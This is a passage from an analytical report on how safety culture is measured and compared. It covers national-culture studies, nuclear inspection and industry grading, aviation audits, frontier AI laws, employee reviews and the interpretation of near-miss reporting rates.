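*The relationship between national culture and safety culture* (Noort, Reader and colleagues, 2016) extended the air traffic work to 13,616 staff in 21 countries and again found lower safety culture scores in countries with higher uncertainty avoidance. This does not independently confirm the earlier result, because the same team ran both studies. The studies also probably share many countries, since only 27 services had joined the team's project by 2013.

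Noort and colleagues worry that a simple league table will always put services from countries with high uncertainty avoidance near the bottom, and so hide good ideas that suit those countries. They propose adjusting the scores statistically for uncertainty avoidance. Suppose that services average 3.0 in high-avoidance countries and 4.0 in low-avoidance ones. After adjustment, a high-avoidance service with 3.3 would rank above a low-avoidance service with 3.8, because only the first beats the average for its group.

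The adjusted score would help a service find a neighbour to learn from, but a passenger should care about the unadjusted score, if it is accurate. If staff at the first service really do hide more errors, the fact that people in similar countries hide even more does not make their aircraft any safer. The same choice between scores would arise in comparing American and Chinese AI companies, for example.

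LSE, the university where Reader worked, says the results support a single model to benchmark safety culture across Europe. But the 2015 paper leaves it to future research to find out "how, and whether" such benchmarking is possible.

### The nuclear forums

The NEA studies national culture without scoring it. NEA's *Country-Specific Safety Culture Forum (CSSCF)* lists forums it has held with the World Association of Nuclear Operators in Sweden (2018), Finland (2019), Canada (2022), Japan (2023) and Switzerland (2024). At each forum, people from the country's nuclear industry and its regulator discussed how national habits affect their work.

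Preparations for the Japanese forum took about a year. NEA staff held 91 interviews and focus groups with 368 people from all 11 of the country's nuclear power companies, a fuel reprocessing company and the regulator. They asked which behaviour and values people considered typically Japanese, then narrowed the conversation to the industry, the company and the working unit. They used the answers to adapt a play about an incident at a nuclear plant.

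In December 2023, 107 people from the Japanese organisations met in Tokyo for two days. Some of them acted out the play, and after each of its four acts the participants discussed it in mixed groups of about 12. The organisers asked people to speak as individuals and to ignore rank.

Diligence was the most common answer in the interviews, but the answers depended on who was speaking. The table gives the number of sessions in which each trait came up.

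| Trait | Executives (28 sessions) | Managers (24) | Workers (24) | Regulator (15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diligence (*majime*) | 7 | 18 | 16 | 5 |
| Conservativeness (*hoshu-teki*) | 3 | 11 | 13 | 3 |
| Harmony (*wa*) | 8 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Not speaking out | 6 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Obedience to superiors (*okami-ishiki*) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

People at different levels of the same company described Japanese culture differently. Only executives mentioned obedience to superiors, even though they were usually interviewed alone and the others in groups, where any given trait has more chances to come up. Managers and workers may take obedience so much for granted that they no longer notice it, or they may not think of themselves as especially obedient.

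Most of the traits can help or harm safety. Diligent staff respect rules and deadlines, but may also apply a rule without questioning it. In NEA's *Country-Specific Safety Culture Forum* (2018), participants in Sweden named trust, freedom and a drive towards shared understanding, but also complacency or national pride. Trust and complacency could both produce favourable questionnaire answers, which is another reason to be cautious about the high scores of northern air traffic services. NEA's *Country-Specific Safety Culture Forum* (2023) reports that the head of Canada's nuclear regulator singled out politeness, a strength that can lead people to avoid difficult conversations.

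The forums do not rank countries, and the 2018 report states that "No national culture is preferable to another". The NEA belongs to 34 governments and has obvious diplomatic reasons to say so, but a ranking would also be unsound, because one based on the faults people named would penalise the most candid country. The NEA noticed, for example, that Japanese participants were very self-critical and rarely mentioned the good side of their traits.

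The lack of comparison is a weakness, however, because people who are asked what is typical of their nation will name something, whether or not other nations share it. People outside Japan have also found it hard to raise concerns, including NASA's engineers and Boeing's employees. After the Canadian forum, the Swedish head of the operators' association said the scenes could have come from Sweden.

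### "Made in Japan"

An earthquake and tsunami on 11 March 2011 caused the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up an independent inquiry, which reported in 2012. In the English edition of the report, the inquiry's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan" and blamed habits such as reflexive obedience and reluctance to question authority. The phrase led nuclear regulators around the world to consider national culture. NEA (2019) quotes a participant in the Finnish forum who said the lessons of Fukushima were one reason for holding it.

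Some comparative evidence supports Kurokawa. In an Institute of Business Ethics survey of employees in 16 countries, those in Japan were the least likely to raise concerns about misconduct and among the least likely to suffer retaliation when they did. A shared habit of not speaking out therefore seems to explain their silence better than fear of punishment does, though perhaps only people with safe complaints come forward.

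But a habit can be real without having caused the accident. If Japanese engineers had followed a strict tsunami standard exactly and kept the plant safe, commentators could have credited the same diligence and respect for authority. An explanation that fits either outcome is little help in predicting the next accident. Critics also objected that blaming a culture excuses the people who made the decisions.

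Regulators can also become too close to the companies they oversee in countries with habits quite different from Japan's. According to Science 2.0, an American committee that studied Fukushima was divided on whether the US nuclear regulator was at risk of this. After Chernobyl, the IAEA's experts criticised Soviet designers and regulators, whose conduct can't be explained by Japanese culture.

A comparison within Japan is more informative. The Onagawa nuclear plant, which belongs to a different company, was closer to the epicentre of the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi but shut down safely, largely because its builders had put it on higher ground. National culture was the same at both plants, so it cannot explain why only Fukushima Daiichi melted down.

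The inquiry also stressed a more specific explanation, that the regulator was not independent. Before the accident it belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In September 2012 the government replaced it with an independent authority and made protection against severe accidents a legal requirement. By 2024 only 12 reactors had restarted, and another ten were still under review. Local governments can influence restarts too, so the regulator was not the only obstacle. Even so, the country kept much of its nuclear industry shut for more than a decade, which suggests that it was not unable to question authority.

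## Judging companies and governments by inspections, audits and laws

A regulator with the power to keep a reactor shut can also send inspectors into the plant. They see documents and repairs that no questionnaire covers, and the company can't refuse to take part.

### How American inspectors look for a weak culture

In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a deep cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Investigators blamed a weak safety culture, which inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had missed. Two years later the NRC's commissioners told their staff to look for such weaknesses. But according to *Results of the Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review* (McKenna, 2023), the commissioners ruled out a regulation on safety culture, a routine inspection of it and surveys of plant staff. Inspectors had to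 rely mainly on what they could observe.

Much of this work falls to resident inspectors, who are NRC employees with offices at the plant. Each site has at least two. They walk around the plant, watch tests and repairs, and read the records of faults that staff have logged. Because they are there every week, it is much harder for a plant to tidy up for them than for a visiting team. Residents can grow too close to the people they inspect, so the NRC has traditionally moved them on after about seven years. The NRC also has trouble filling the posts, and reports that seven resident offices fell below 90% staffing in 2025.

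Inspectors look for cultural weakness indirectly, through technical faults:

1. An inspector finds that the company fell short of a standard, for example because a technician skipped a step in a pump test.
2. If the lapse is more than minor, the inspector records a finding and grades it from green (very low significance) through white and yellow to red. About 99% of results are green.
3. The inspector decides what contributed most to the lapse and attaches a tag for it. Until 2026 there were 23 tags: 14 for human performance, six for finding and fixing problems, and three for freedom to raise concerns.
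4. Regional staff count the tags over 12 months. Under NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), 20 tags for human performance or 12 for finding and fixing problems make a "theme". The same theme in three assessments in a row becomes a formal issue, which the NRC announces in a letter to the company.

McKenna's team used data from 2007 to 2021 to test whether the tags predicted closer oversight. Among plants under routine inspection, 42% of those with at least 14 human-performance tags in a year moved to closer oversight the next year, compared with 18% of the others. For tags about finding and fixing problems, with a threshold of six, the figures were 43% and 17%.

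Few questionnaires have predictive evidence this good, but the warning is rough. More than half of the flagged plants did not get worse. If the flagged plants were roughly the worst tenth, as the review describes them, about four-fifths of the plants that did get worse had not been flagged.

It is also unclear whether the tags measure culture. Inspectors attach one to about 80% of green findings every year, so a plant with many tags is usually a plant with many findings. The review does not report whether tags predict trouble better than a plain count of findings. The outcome, closer oversight, is also not independent, because it depends largely on the NRC's own findings. Gavrilas (2025), in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process*, adds that plants with themes were nearly twice as likely to have a "precursor" event, one that raises the risk of damage to the reactor core.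 But the NRC's definition of a precursor includes some white findings, so that test is partly circular too.

### Getting a company to act

Noticing a weak safety culture is easier than getting a company to act on it. Two nuclear plants already had formal issues in 2008, when declining performance moved them to the third of the NRC's levels of oversight. Inspectors accepted the companies' own analysis of their culture and chose not to do an independent one. By 2011 one plant was at the fourth level and the other was under a special regime for plants that have shut down with serious problems.

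At the fourth level, the NRC assesses the culture itself, with methods much like those of an inquiry. Under guidance from NRC (2019), at least two assessors independently collect information from each group of staff, and the NRC picks focus group members at random. Five plants have had this assessment since 2006, and none has later returned to the third or fourth level. This may be a success, as McKenna says, but plants at their worst tend to improve anyway, and two of the five, Fort Calhoun and Pilgrim, have closed permanently.

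The NRC treats fear of speaking up separately because the ban on retaliation is the only part of safety culture that American nuclear regulations cover directly. In one case, the NRC asked a company to look into its radiation protection department. The company found that people there were afraid to raise concerns, and it made changes. A follow-up inspection found that the fear had gone before the department's work suffered. Inspectors had used the tags for such fear only three times by the date of the review, probably because they have little to write up when nobody raises a concern, though fear may also be rare at nuclear plants.

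### When the counting rules change

Between 2015 and mid-2025 the NRC opened only two formal issues. Under the older rule, which counted four findings with the same tag as a theme, there would have been 89 themes, and half of those lasted only one assessment period. Gavrilas concludes that companies correct their problems in time, but some inspectors think the thresholds are too high.

Another explanation is a change in how the NRC screened findings. Green findings fell by almost 75% between 2015 and 2020, which McKenna attributes mainly to this change. After a drop of that size, a plant that would once have received 24 human-performance tags in a year would have received about six, below the threshold of 20, even if its staff behaved no differently.

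The counts are about to shrink again. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) records the commissioners' decision to replace the 23 tags with three broad areas. They also told staff to reconsider the thresholds, but the May 2026 manual still sets them at 20 and 12. NRC (2026) expects a wider reform to cut routine inspection hours by about 38% and produce fewer findings of very low significance. Some lapses stopped counting as findings on 18 May 2026 (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process*, 2026).

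The case for these changes is reasonable. Inspectors and plant staff spent a lot of time choosing among 23 tags for a trivial fault when several often fitted. But the NRC gets its early warning by counting trivial faults, so the reform will probably weaken that warning. A plant with fewer tags in 2027 than in 2024 will not necessarily have improved.

The commissioners also decided that several white findings will no longer move a plant to the third level of oversight, where inspectors independently check whether culture contributed to the problems. Gavrilas argued that no plant had reached that level through white findings in ten years. This was partly because the NRC had already raised the number required from two to three in 2015. One plant then had three white findings in the same area within four years without getting this check, and later had a more serious yellow finding. In a September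 2026 letter, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the NRC had adequately evaluated the combined effect of its reforms on safety and independent oversight.

### Grades that the public does not see

The American nuclear industry also inspects itself. It set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, and pays for all of its work. INPO's teams grade each plant from 1, the best, to 4, which indicates significant operational problems.

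Bradshaw (2021), a union representative, describes an INPO visit to the Nine Mile Point plant in New York State. Twenty evaluators spent two weeks observing work by every group on the site, then reported five strengths and two areas for improvement to the plant. The plant had a grade of 2 at the time and hoped for a 1. INPO does not publish its results, so outsiders can know this only because the union put it in a newsletter.

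Keeping grades secret has advantages. A plant manager who expects the report to be published will probably show evaluators as little as possible, and a low public grade could bring the political pressure that led researchers to withhold the names of Europe's air traffic services. Secret grades can still have consequences, because the utilities' chief executives see how their plants compare and the industry's insurer has used the grades to set premiums.

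INPO's grades may also be more informative than the public ones, which barely distinguish one reactor from another. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, 90 of the 95 American reactors got the NRC's top rating for 2025 and the other five got the second-highest.

But outsiders can't check whether a plant rated 3 goes on to have more accidents than one rated 1. The utilities that INPO rates also run it. At the time of NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, INPO's board consisted of 12 chief executives and two presidents from member utilities. Their interest in protecting the industry gives them a reason to be strict with each other, since an accident at one plant would damage them all, but also a reason to keep bad news quiet.

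The NRC reviews INPO's assessments under an agreement between the two bodies, which seems a sensible compromise as long as it also makes its own inspections. Gavrilas suggests relying more on the industry's assessments if the NRC ever abolished its culture tags, but that would leave the public with very little information. INPO could answer much of the objection by releasing old grades without the plants' names, so researchers could test them.

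### Ladders of maturity

Some consultants and regulators rank companies on a ladder of maturity. The American sociologist Ron Westrum classed organisations as pathological, bureaucratic or generative by how they treat information. Patrick Hudson, a psychologist who worked with the oil company Shell, later expanded these three types into five steps. The example in the table is an operator who reports a small leak.

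| Step | What probably happens to the report |
|---|---|
| Pathological | The supervisor tells the operator to keep quiet |
| Reactive | Nothing, until a leak hurts someone |
| Calculative | It goes into a database, and managers count how many reports came in |
| Proactive | Engineers look for the same weakness in similar pipes |
| Generative | The operator helps to fix the cause, and managers worry if reports stop coming |

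The ladder is popular because people recognise their workplace in it and can see what the next step would look like. Hudson and two colleagues developed the descriptions by interviewing 26 experienced oil and gas executives. The interviews show that the steps make sense to people in the industry, but not that companies climb them in order or that companies on higher steps have fewer accidents.

*Development of a safety culture model and measure* (Shaw, 2023) offers some indirect evidence. It describes a questionnaire that the UK's nuclear regulator commissioned and 3,480 staff at 15 nuclear organisations answered. The regulator's inspectors separately rated each organisation's safety performance. Organisations rated high or medium scored better than those rated low on all six themes of the questionnaire, but those rated high scored better than those rated medium on only three: senior leadership,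 accountability and reporting.

This supports a rough order from worse to better, which any ladder needs. It gives less support for distinct steps, because half of the themes did not separate the top group from the middle one. But with about five organisations in each group, a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed. Inspectors and staff may also share a general impression of a company, so their agreement does not prove that either is right about its accident risk.

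Testing the ladder properly would mean following the same companies for years to see whether they pass through each step. Shaw cites a critical review of maturity models as one reason to think that some existing measures lack strong validity. Key, Hu and colleagues (2023) likewise complain in *Safety Culture Assessment and Continuous Improvement in Aviation* that many assessment tools are poorly validated, expensive or proprietary.

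A single step on the ladder can also hide differences inside a company. On Snorre A, the crew coped well in the emergency, but engineers on land had planned the work badly. An assessor would have had to put the two groups on different steps, or give the company an average step that described neither group. A ladder is probably most useful for starting an argument among a company's staff about where they stand, and least useful for ranking companies.

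### Who checks the regulator?

Inspectors may miss a weak safety culture because their own agency has one. A US House of Representatives committee investigating the 737 MAX crashes found that senior managers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had gone against their own technical experts to support Boeing's business interests. *The Safety Culture of the Regulator* (McBride, 2021) summarises the committee's findings, which include the results of a 2016 survey of FAA staff. The survey identified senior leaders' response to industry pressure as the central problem, and reported a perception that the safety branch was "moving further away from its safety mission".

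That was two years before the first crash, so hindsight can't have shaped the answers, though it may have shaped the committee's choice to quote them.

The law that Congress passed in 2020 requires the FAA to monitor safety culture both in the companies it regulates and in the agency itself. *A Targeted Review of Safety Culture Interventions* (Beckel, Yetter and Worthington, 2026) mentions two tools that FAA-funded researchers have developed since. One is a yearly survey of the FAA's own staff, based on the IAEA's ten traits. The other is a method for inspectors to record cultural concerns they notice on routine visits. For example, an inspector checking maintenance records could record a mechanic's remark that nobody reports mistakes any more. NRC inspectors, by contrast, can attach their agency's tags only to a finding.

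Repeating the survey every year is a good idea because comparing an agency with its own past avoids many of the problems of comparing different industries or countries. But a fall in scores could still come from a pay freeze or an unpopular reorganisation, just as unhappy bus drivers in Norway gave their companies lower marks for safety.

For nuclear regulators, the NEA published five principles in 2016:

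- Leaders at every level show that safety comes first.
- All staff take personal responsibility for setting the standard.
- The agency encourages cooperation and open communication, including ways to object to its decisions.
- It works systematically and looks at safety as a whole.
- It keeps learning and assesses itself.

McBride describes how regulators in 17 countries try to follow the principles. Some send new inspectors to work for a week or two at a nuclear site they will not oversee, sometimes including a night shift in the control room. One takes its staff to Fukushima Daiichi. These methods seem useful for training, but the principles have no thresholds, and a regulator that assesses itself against them faces the same temptations as a company that assesses itself.

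Dissent inside the NRC shows how hard it is to apply the principle of open communication. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017) argues, from surveys of NRC employees, that far too many of them fear reprisals. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) calls for the agency to hear differing views "without consuming disproportionate resources". Both organisations are advocacy groups. Counting formal objections would not settle whether employees feel free to dissent, because a low number could mean that they are content or that they are frightened.

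### Auditing whole countries

Aviation has the most developed system for checking regulators from outside. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, has audited its member states' safety oversight since 1999. Its auditors work through several hundred questions on eight subjects. They check that the state has aviation laws, detailed regulations, an authority with real powers, qualified inspectors and technical guidance for them. They also check that the authority licenses people and companies properly, monitors them and gets safety problems fixed.

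A state's ICAO score is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer. ICAO asks every state the same questions and sends people to look at the evidence, so the score distinguishes a country that has inspectors from one that only has a law requiring them.

The score gives every question equal weight, however, so a state with a few missing manuals can score the same as one that rarely follows up on dangerous faults. It is also a poor measure of whether officials stand up to a powerful company. The United States has long scored far above the world average, including while the FAA was approving the 737 MAX.

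Khadivar and colleagues (2025) analysed safety data from 70 countries. According to Beckel and colleagues, they found that airlines had better safety records in countries with well-developed aviation infrastructure, stricter regulations and legal enforcement. But such countries are usually also richer, with newer aircraft, better airports and better weather forecasts, and a comparison at one point in time can't easily separate these causes. A stronger test would be to check whether safety records improved more in countries that tightened their rules than in neighbouring countries.

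Small countries are a further difficulty, because they have too few flights for even a clean decade to be good evidence of strong oversight.

### Is Europe more cautious than America?

Some scholars compare how cautious whole societies are by looking at their laws. In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), the American political scientist David Vogel argues that the United States generally had stricter rules on health and environmental risks than Europe from the 1960s until about 1990, and that Europe then overtook it. Europe's restrictions on genetically modified food and on hormones in beef are well-known examples of its stricter rules. Vogel attributes the change mainly to politics, with European governments responding to voters' growing alarm about such risks while American politics became more hostile to new regulation.

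Jonathan Wiener, an American legal scholar, and several colleagues objected that famous cases are a biased sample. People remember hormones in beef because Europe and America disagreed about them, and forget the many risks that both treat alike. The researchers therefore listed almost 3,000 risks, drew 100 at random, and judged whether European or American rules on each were stricter in every year from 1970 to 2004.

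Averaged over the 100 risks, they found no significant difference for the period as a whole. There was a modest shift towards greater European precaution after about 1990, in the direction Vogel describes. But trends varied widely, and for the largest group of risks the relative position never changed.

Wiener's method is better for answering questions about Europe and America in general, for the same reason that the Baker panel was right to visit refineries that had not exploded. But it gives a minor hazard as much weight as climate change, so Vogel could be right about the risks voters care about most even though the average hardly changed. Either way, knowing that a government is strict about food doesn't help much in predicting how it will treat another technology.

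### Laws on frontier AI

Laws on the most capable AI models vary in the same way. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks and what they will do about them. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. The law protects staff who report serious dangers.

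The European Union's AI Act covers more of how a company works. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply and asks developers to promote a healthy risk culture. One of its suggested indicators is that anonymous surveys find staff comfortable raising concerns, but these surveys have the same weaknesses as other safety culture questionnaires.

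China requires more before release. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities if their public chatbots could influence opinion. Much of the testing concerns what the model writes, including content the government considers a threat to its power or to social order. One could therefore call China's approach the most cautious of the three, although much of that caution is arguably political.

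Ranking the three by strictness would require deciding which risks count, and would still leave out what happens in practice. The text of the rules can be misleading, as American nuclear regulation shows. The NRC's policy on safety culture is an expectation and not a requirement, according to its slides for the National Academies, yet the agency has spent 20 years looking for cultural weakness. Conversely, a strict law has little effect if the officials who enforce it lack the staff or the independence to question what companies tell them.

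Companies may also do more than a law requires, or comply only on paper. A developer can publish a safety framework that its engineers have never read, and Boeing's employees knew little about the safety model their company had officially adopted. AI has no counterpart to ICAO's audits, so it is hard to find out how many qualified people each government employs to read developers' reports, or how often those people have asked a company to change its plans.

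## Records, reports and online reviews as signs of culture

Anyone can read a company's annual report, the lawsuits against it and what former employees write about it online, without the right of entry that inspectors need or the willing staff that questionnaires depend on. An unobtrusive indicator is a sign of culture that researchers take from existing records or texts like these, without questioning staff.

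The American psychologist Eugene Webb and three colleagues argued for such measures in a 1966 book. They worried that asking people about something can change what they say or do. This problem is probably worst where safety culture is worst. A company with something to hide can turn researchers away, and its staff may be too frightened to answer honestly or too used to a shortcut to mention it. A survey of everyone can also miss trouble in a small group. At Barings Bank, favourable answers from the rest of the staff would have outweighed any signs of trouble from one trading desk in Singapore.

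### What researchers have counted

Reader, Gillespie and colleagues (2020), in *Unobtrusive Indicators of Culture for Organizations*, sorted through 2,060 empirical articles on organisational culture from before 2018. Only 35 used unobtrusive data, while more than 1,000 used surveys. The 35 articles contained 135 indicators from 16 kinds of source, such as these:

| Source | What researchers look at | What it may show | Why it can mislead |
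|---|---|---|---|
| Annual reports | How often they mention competition | How much leaders care about productivity | Managers write them to impress investors |
| Executive pay | Whether pay depends on performance | What the board wants from managers | Other staff may have different priorities |
| Complaints in court | Lawsuits over the treatment of employees | How managers treat staff | The number also depends on who is willing to sue |
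| Employee reviews | Words about goals and results | What staff experience as the priority | Unhappy employees may write more often |

The team then graded the indicators and rejected 54 as signs of culture, often because it was unclear whose values they reflected. Only 12 received the top grade, which required evidence of sound measurement and a link with some outcome. One of these came from 1.8 million employee reviews. Where staff wrote a lot about results, the company's value tended to rise in the short term and fall in the long term.

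None of the 12 was about safety. They covered attitudes to results, customers, teamwork and the treatment of employees, and the outcomes included profits, dismissals and fraud cases. So the review contains no evidence that a public record can predict accidents.

Two-thirds of the 135 indicators also concern only managers. The small weight of product safety in Boeing's executive bonuses is the same sort of indicator. It is good evidence of the board's priorities, but very weak evidence of whether a mechanic on the night shift feels free to stop work.

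Counting words is also risky, because a company may write about innovation because it has too little of it, and an employee who mentions ethics may be praising an honest boss or describing a fraud. Reader and colleagues suggest checking whether the word appears under the "pros" or the "cons" of a review. This check can't be used on annual reports or the policies that AI companies publish, which have no such headings.

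### One culture or several?

In *Developing a battery of measures for unobtrusive indicators of organisational culture*, Reader and Gillespie (2023) tried to combine many indicators into one assessment. They began with more than 200 and kept 83, from seven sources that included executives' conference calls with investors, employee reviews, and Google searches pairing a company's name with a word such as "strike". The indicators were meant to cover eight aspects of culture, including integrity and governance. They applied the indicators to 312 large European companies, using data from 2017.

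The indicators mostly clustered by source. Those from employee reviews tended to rise and fall together, as did those from Google searches, even when they were supposed to measure different things. If each company had a single culture, all the indicators of integrity should move together, whatever their source. For example, a company whose executives speak frankly to investors should also have employees who describe honest managers.

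Reader and Gillespie think this may be because each source reflects a different group, such as managers, employees or the public. If so, a company has several cultures. That fits what happened on Snorre A, where the crew and the engineers on land performed very differently.

Another possible explanation is that measurements from the same source share the same errors. If a company's review page attracts angry former staff, its scores for integrity and teamwork will fall together, even if everyone in the company has the same values. A comparison with separate surveys of managers and staff could help settle the question, but the study did not include one.

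The battery also predicted very little. Scores for customer focus had a correlation of 0.19 with the next year's return on capital, so they accounted for less than 4% of its variation. The average of all 83 indicators added almost nothing to a forecast based on the company's size and sector. The study did not test whether the scores predict accidents or scandals.

A single culture score from public data therefore looks like a bad idea. Differences between sources may be more useful. For example, if managers keep telling investors that the company is open while employees write that nobody listens, the contradiction is worth investigating.

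### How a program reads a review

Most research on employee reviews uses Glassdoor, a website where people rate and describe their employers anonymously. The simplest way to score the text is to count words from a list. Reader and Gillespie started each list with a few typical words, used software to find similar ones, and then read every match for four companies to remove words that fitted badly.

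Newer programs turn each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. "My boss hates bad news" and "Never tell your manager about a problem" share no words, but their embeddings should be similar.

Septiandri, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering organisational pride and psychological safety from glassdoor reviews*, used embeddings to score 430,000 reviews of 318 large American companies from 2008 to 2020 for both qualities. Psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can take risks and speak openly, was high in information technology and low in communications and health care. Pride in the company followed a different pattern, with high scores in energy and utilities. Some companies scored high on pride and low on psychological safety, which is worrying because proud employees who keep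 quiet could make a dangerous company look healthy.

The low score for health care agrees with the results of questionnaires given to hospital staff and naval aviators. But reviewers in different industries may also choose to write about different things. A programmer who can easily find another job may write more freely about the boss than a nurse in a town with one hospital.

Researchers can check such scores against the judgements of people who read a sample of the reviews, or against the reviewers' star ratings. Narayanan used star ratings in *Toward a Natural Language Processing-based Model for Workplace Culture Scoring* and found moderate accuracy. Both checks test whether the program interpreted the reviews correctly, but not whether the reviewers were right about their companies.

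*Tone at the Bottom* (Campbell and Shang, 2021) used Glassdoor reviews to measure the risk of corporate misconduct. The measure could predict future violations, according to Good Jobs First, an American group whose database of company violations the study used. Words in reviews that signalled a higher risk included "favoritism", "harass" and "hostile", but also "compliance" and "strict".

This is the most encouraging result for employee reviews, because the events happened after the reviews were written. I would still want to see it hold within a single industry, since reviewers at tightly regulated companies probably write more about compliance, and those companies also have more rules they could break.

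*Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction* reports that employees' ratings of a company fall after its misconduct becomes public, so reviews written after a scandal cannot be used to predict it.

### Who writes the reviews

For *An assessment of organisational culture in Australian hospitals using employee online reviews*, Pavithra and Westbrook (2022) collected every usable review of four hospitals from three job websites, and found only 103 over six years. They sorted the reviews by hand because a word such as "challenge" can be praise or a complaint.

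About 73% of the reviews were positive, so these sites do not attract only angry people. But former employees wrote 16 of the 18 negative reviews. Around 27% of reviews by former employees were negative, compared with 5% of those by current employees. Perhaps people speak more freely once they have left, or perhaps unhappy employees are more likely to leave.

Only two of the 103 reviews mentioned risk management. The websites have prompts for topics such as pay, careers and management, and reviewers tend to write about those topics, so a hospital may be dangerous even if its reviews never mention danger.

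The numbers are small in Britain as well. *Peering through the Glassdoor* (Kalvapalle and Reader, 2026) analysed reviews by 531 employees of the National Health Service (NHS) from 2008 to 2017 and found 1,743 issues, mainly about management, working relationships, staff wellbeing and patient care. The 2025 NHS staff survey had 766,285 respondents across 206 trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services in England, according to Picker's *NHS staff report increasing pressure on staffing levels, wellbeing and engagement*. The 531 reviewers would average fewer than three per trust across that many trusts.

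Nobody could rank hospitals on that basis. The reviews are better for finding out what kinds of problem exist. Kalvapalle and Reader argue that staff can describe things patients never see, such as how the organisation works internally.

### More danger or more candour?

Near-miss reports come from inside the organisation and deal directly with safety, which makes them look like a much better indicator. The trouble is that the number of reports depends on two things:

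reports = events × share of events that staff report

A rise in reports can mean that more is going wrong or that staff have become more willing to report problems. Managers see only the total number of reports, and so do outsiders who read the incidents that AI companies disclose.

The NHS set up a national reporting system in 2003. It had collected over four million reports by the time of *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations*, while an American aviation scheme had collected about 1.25 million since 1976. The same article finds little evidence that care had become safer. Regulators nevertheless use the reports to assess hospitals, as Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) note in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*

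Ranking hospitals by the number of errors their staff report could make some of the worst look better than they are. England's health care regulator found that staff at the trusts it rated inadequate were significantly more likely to see harmful errors but less likely to report them, according to HSJ's *Revealed*.

In *Nurses' perceptions of patient safety culture* (2020), Granel, Manresa-Domínguez and colleagues found that nurses at two Catalan hospitals sometimes left incidents unreported because they feared punishment. Staff may also stay silent because reporting seems pointless. The National Guardian's Office (2025), which supports NHS workers who speak up, says that 90.7% of midwives feel able to report errors and near misses, but only 55.1% are confident that their concerns will lead to action.

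### Two sites

Suppose site A has 20 events in a year and its staff report 18 of them. Site B has 60 events and its staff report 12. Anyone who sees only the reports will think A is more dangerous, although B has three times as many events.

The following year, B's reports jump to 30. Either events have risen to 150 and staff still report a fifth of them, or there are still 60 events and staff now report half. We could tell which happened from other data. The table adds invented but plausible figures, assuming that one event in ten is serious.

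| | Site A | Site B | B next year, if danger rose | B next year, if candour rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events (unknown to managers) | 20 | 60 | 150 | 60 |
| Reports | 18 | 12 | 30 | 30 |
| Reports of serious events | 2 (11%) | 4 (33%) | 10 (33%) | 6 (20%) |
| Signed reports | 16 (89%) | 2 (17%) | 5 (17%) | 18 (60%) |
| Typical time to repair | 6 days | 70 days | 90 days | 25 days |
| Events in an automatic log | 10 | 30 | 75 | 30 |
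| Logged events that staff also reported | 9 | 6 | 15 | 15 |

Serious events are harder to hide, so staff at B report four of their six serious events but only eight of the 54 minor ones. A high share of serious reports may mean that many minor events go unreported, though it could also mean that the work is more hazardous. When the total jumps, the number of serious reports is a better guide to the cause. At B, it would rise from four to ten if danger had grown, but only to six if staff had become more candid, because they were already reporting most of the serious events. Managers can spoil this sign by setting a target for the number of reports, which staff can meet by reporting trivial events.

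People are more likely to sign a report if they do not expect punishment. The share of signed reports is a useful indicator of safety culture only where the form lets people choose whether to sign.

Quick repairs give staff a reason to keep reporting. But a manager can mark a leaking valve as fixed while it still leaks, so someone has to check the repair. Some repairs also take longer for good reasons, such as a wait for parts.

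These three signs are mostly about candour. To measure danger, a site needs a count that does not depend on anyone's willingness to report, such as a log from pressure sensors. The log need not catch everything, because its overlap with the reports gives an estimate of the total:

estimated events = reports × logged events / logged events that staff also reported

For A this is 18 × 10 / 9 = 20, and for B it is 12 × 30 / 6 = 60. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some fish and counting how many of the marked ones are in the next catch.

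The estimate assumes that staff report logged events as often as unlogged ones. If B's staff know what the sensors record, they may report ten of the 30 logged events and only two of the rest. The estimate then falls to 12 × 30 / 10 = 36, below the true total of 60, so even this method can make a secretive site look safer than it is. Hospitals have no sensors to record most of their mistakes, but doctors from elsewhere can read a random sample of patients' files and check how many of the errors they find were reported.

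## Attempts to change a safety culture

Most evidence about safety culture comes from comparing organisations as they are. These comparisons leave open whether a good culture prevents accidents or whether something else, such as new equipment, improves the culture and reduces accidents. Causation can also run the other way, with injuries lowering climate scores. A randomised trial avoids much of this uncertainty. If researchers pick supervisors at random and get them to treat safety differently, old machines should be about as common in those supervisors' crews as in the rest. If those crews then have fewer injuries, the change in supervision is probably the reason.

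### Feedback for supervisors

Workers have an understandable reason to skip safety gear. Earplugs, for example, are uncomfortable right away, while the hearing loss they prevent would take years to develop. Dov Zohar thought supervisors could offset this discomfort by promptly rewarding safe work with their attention.

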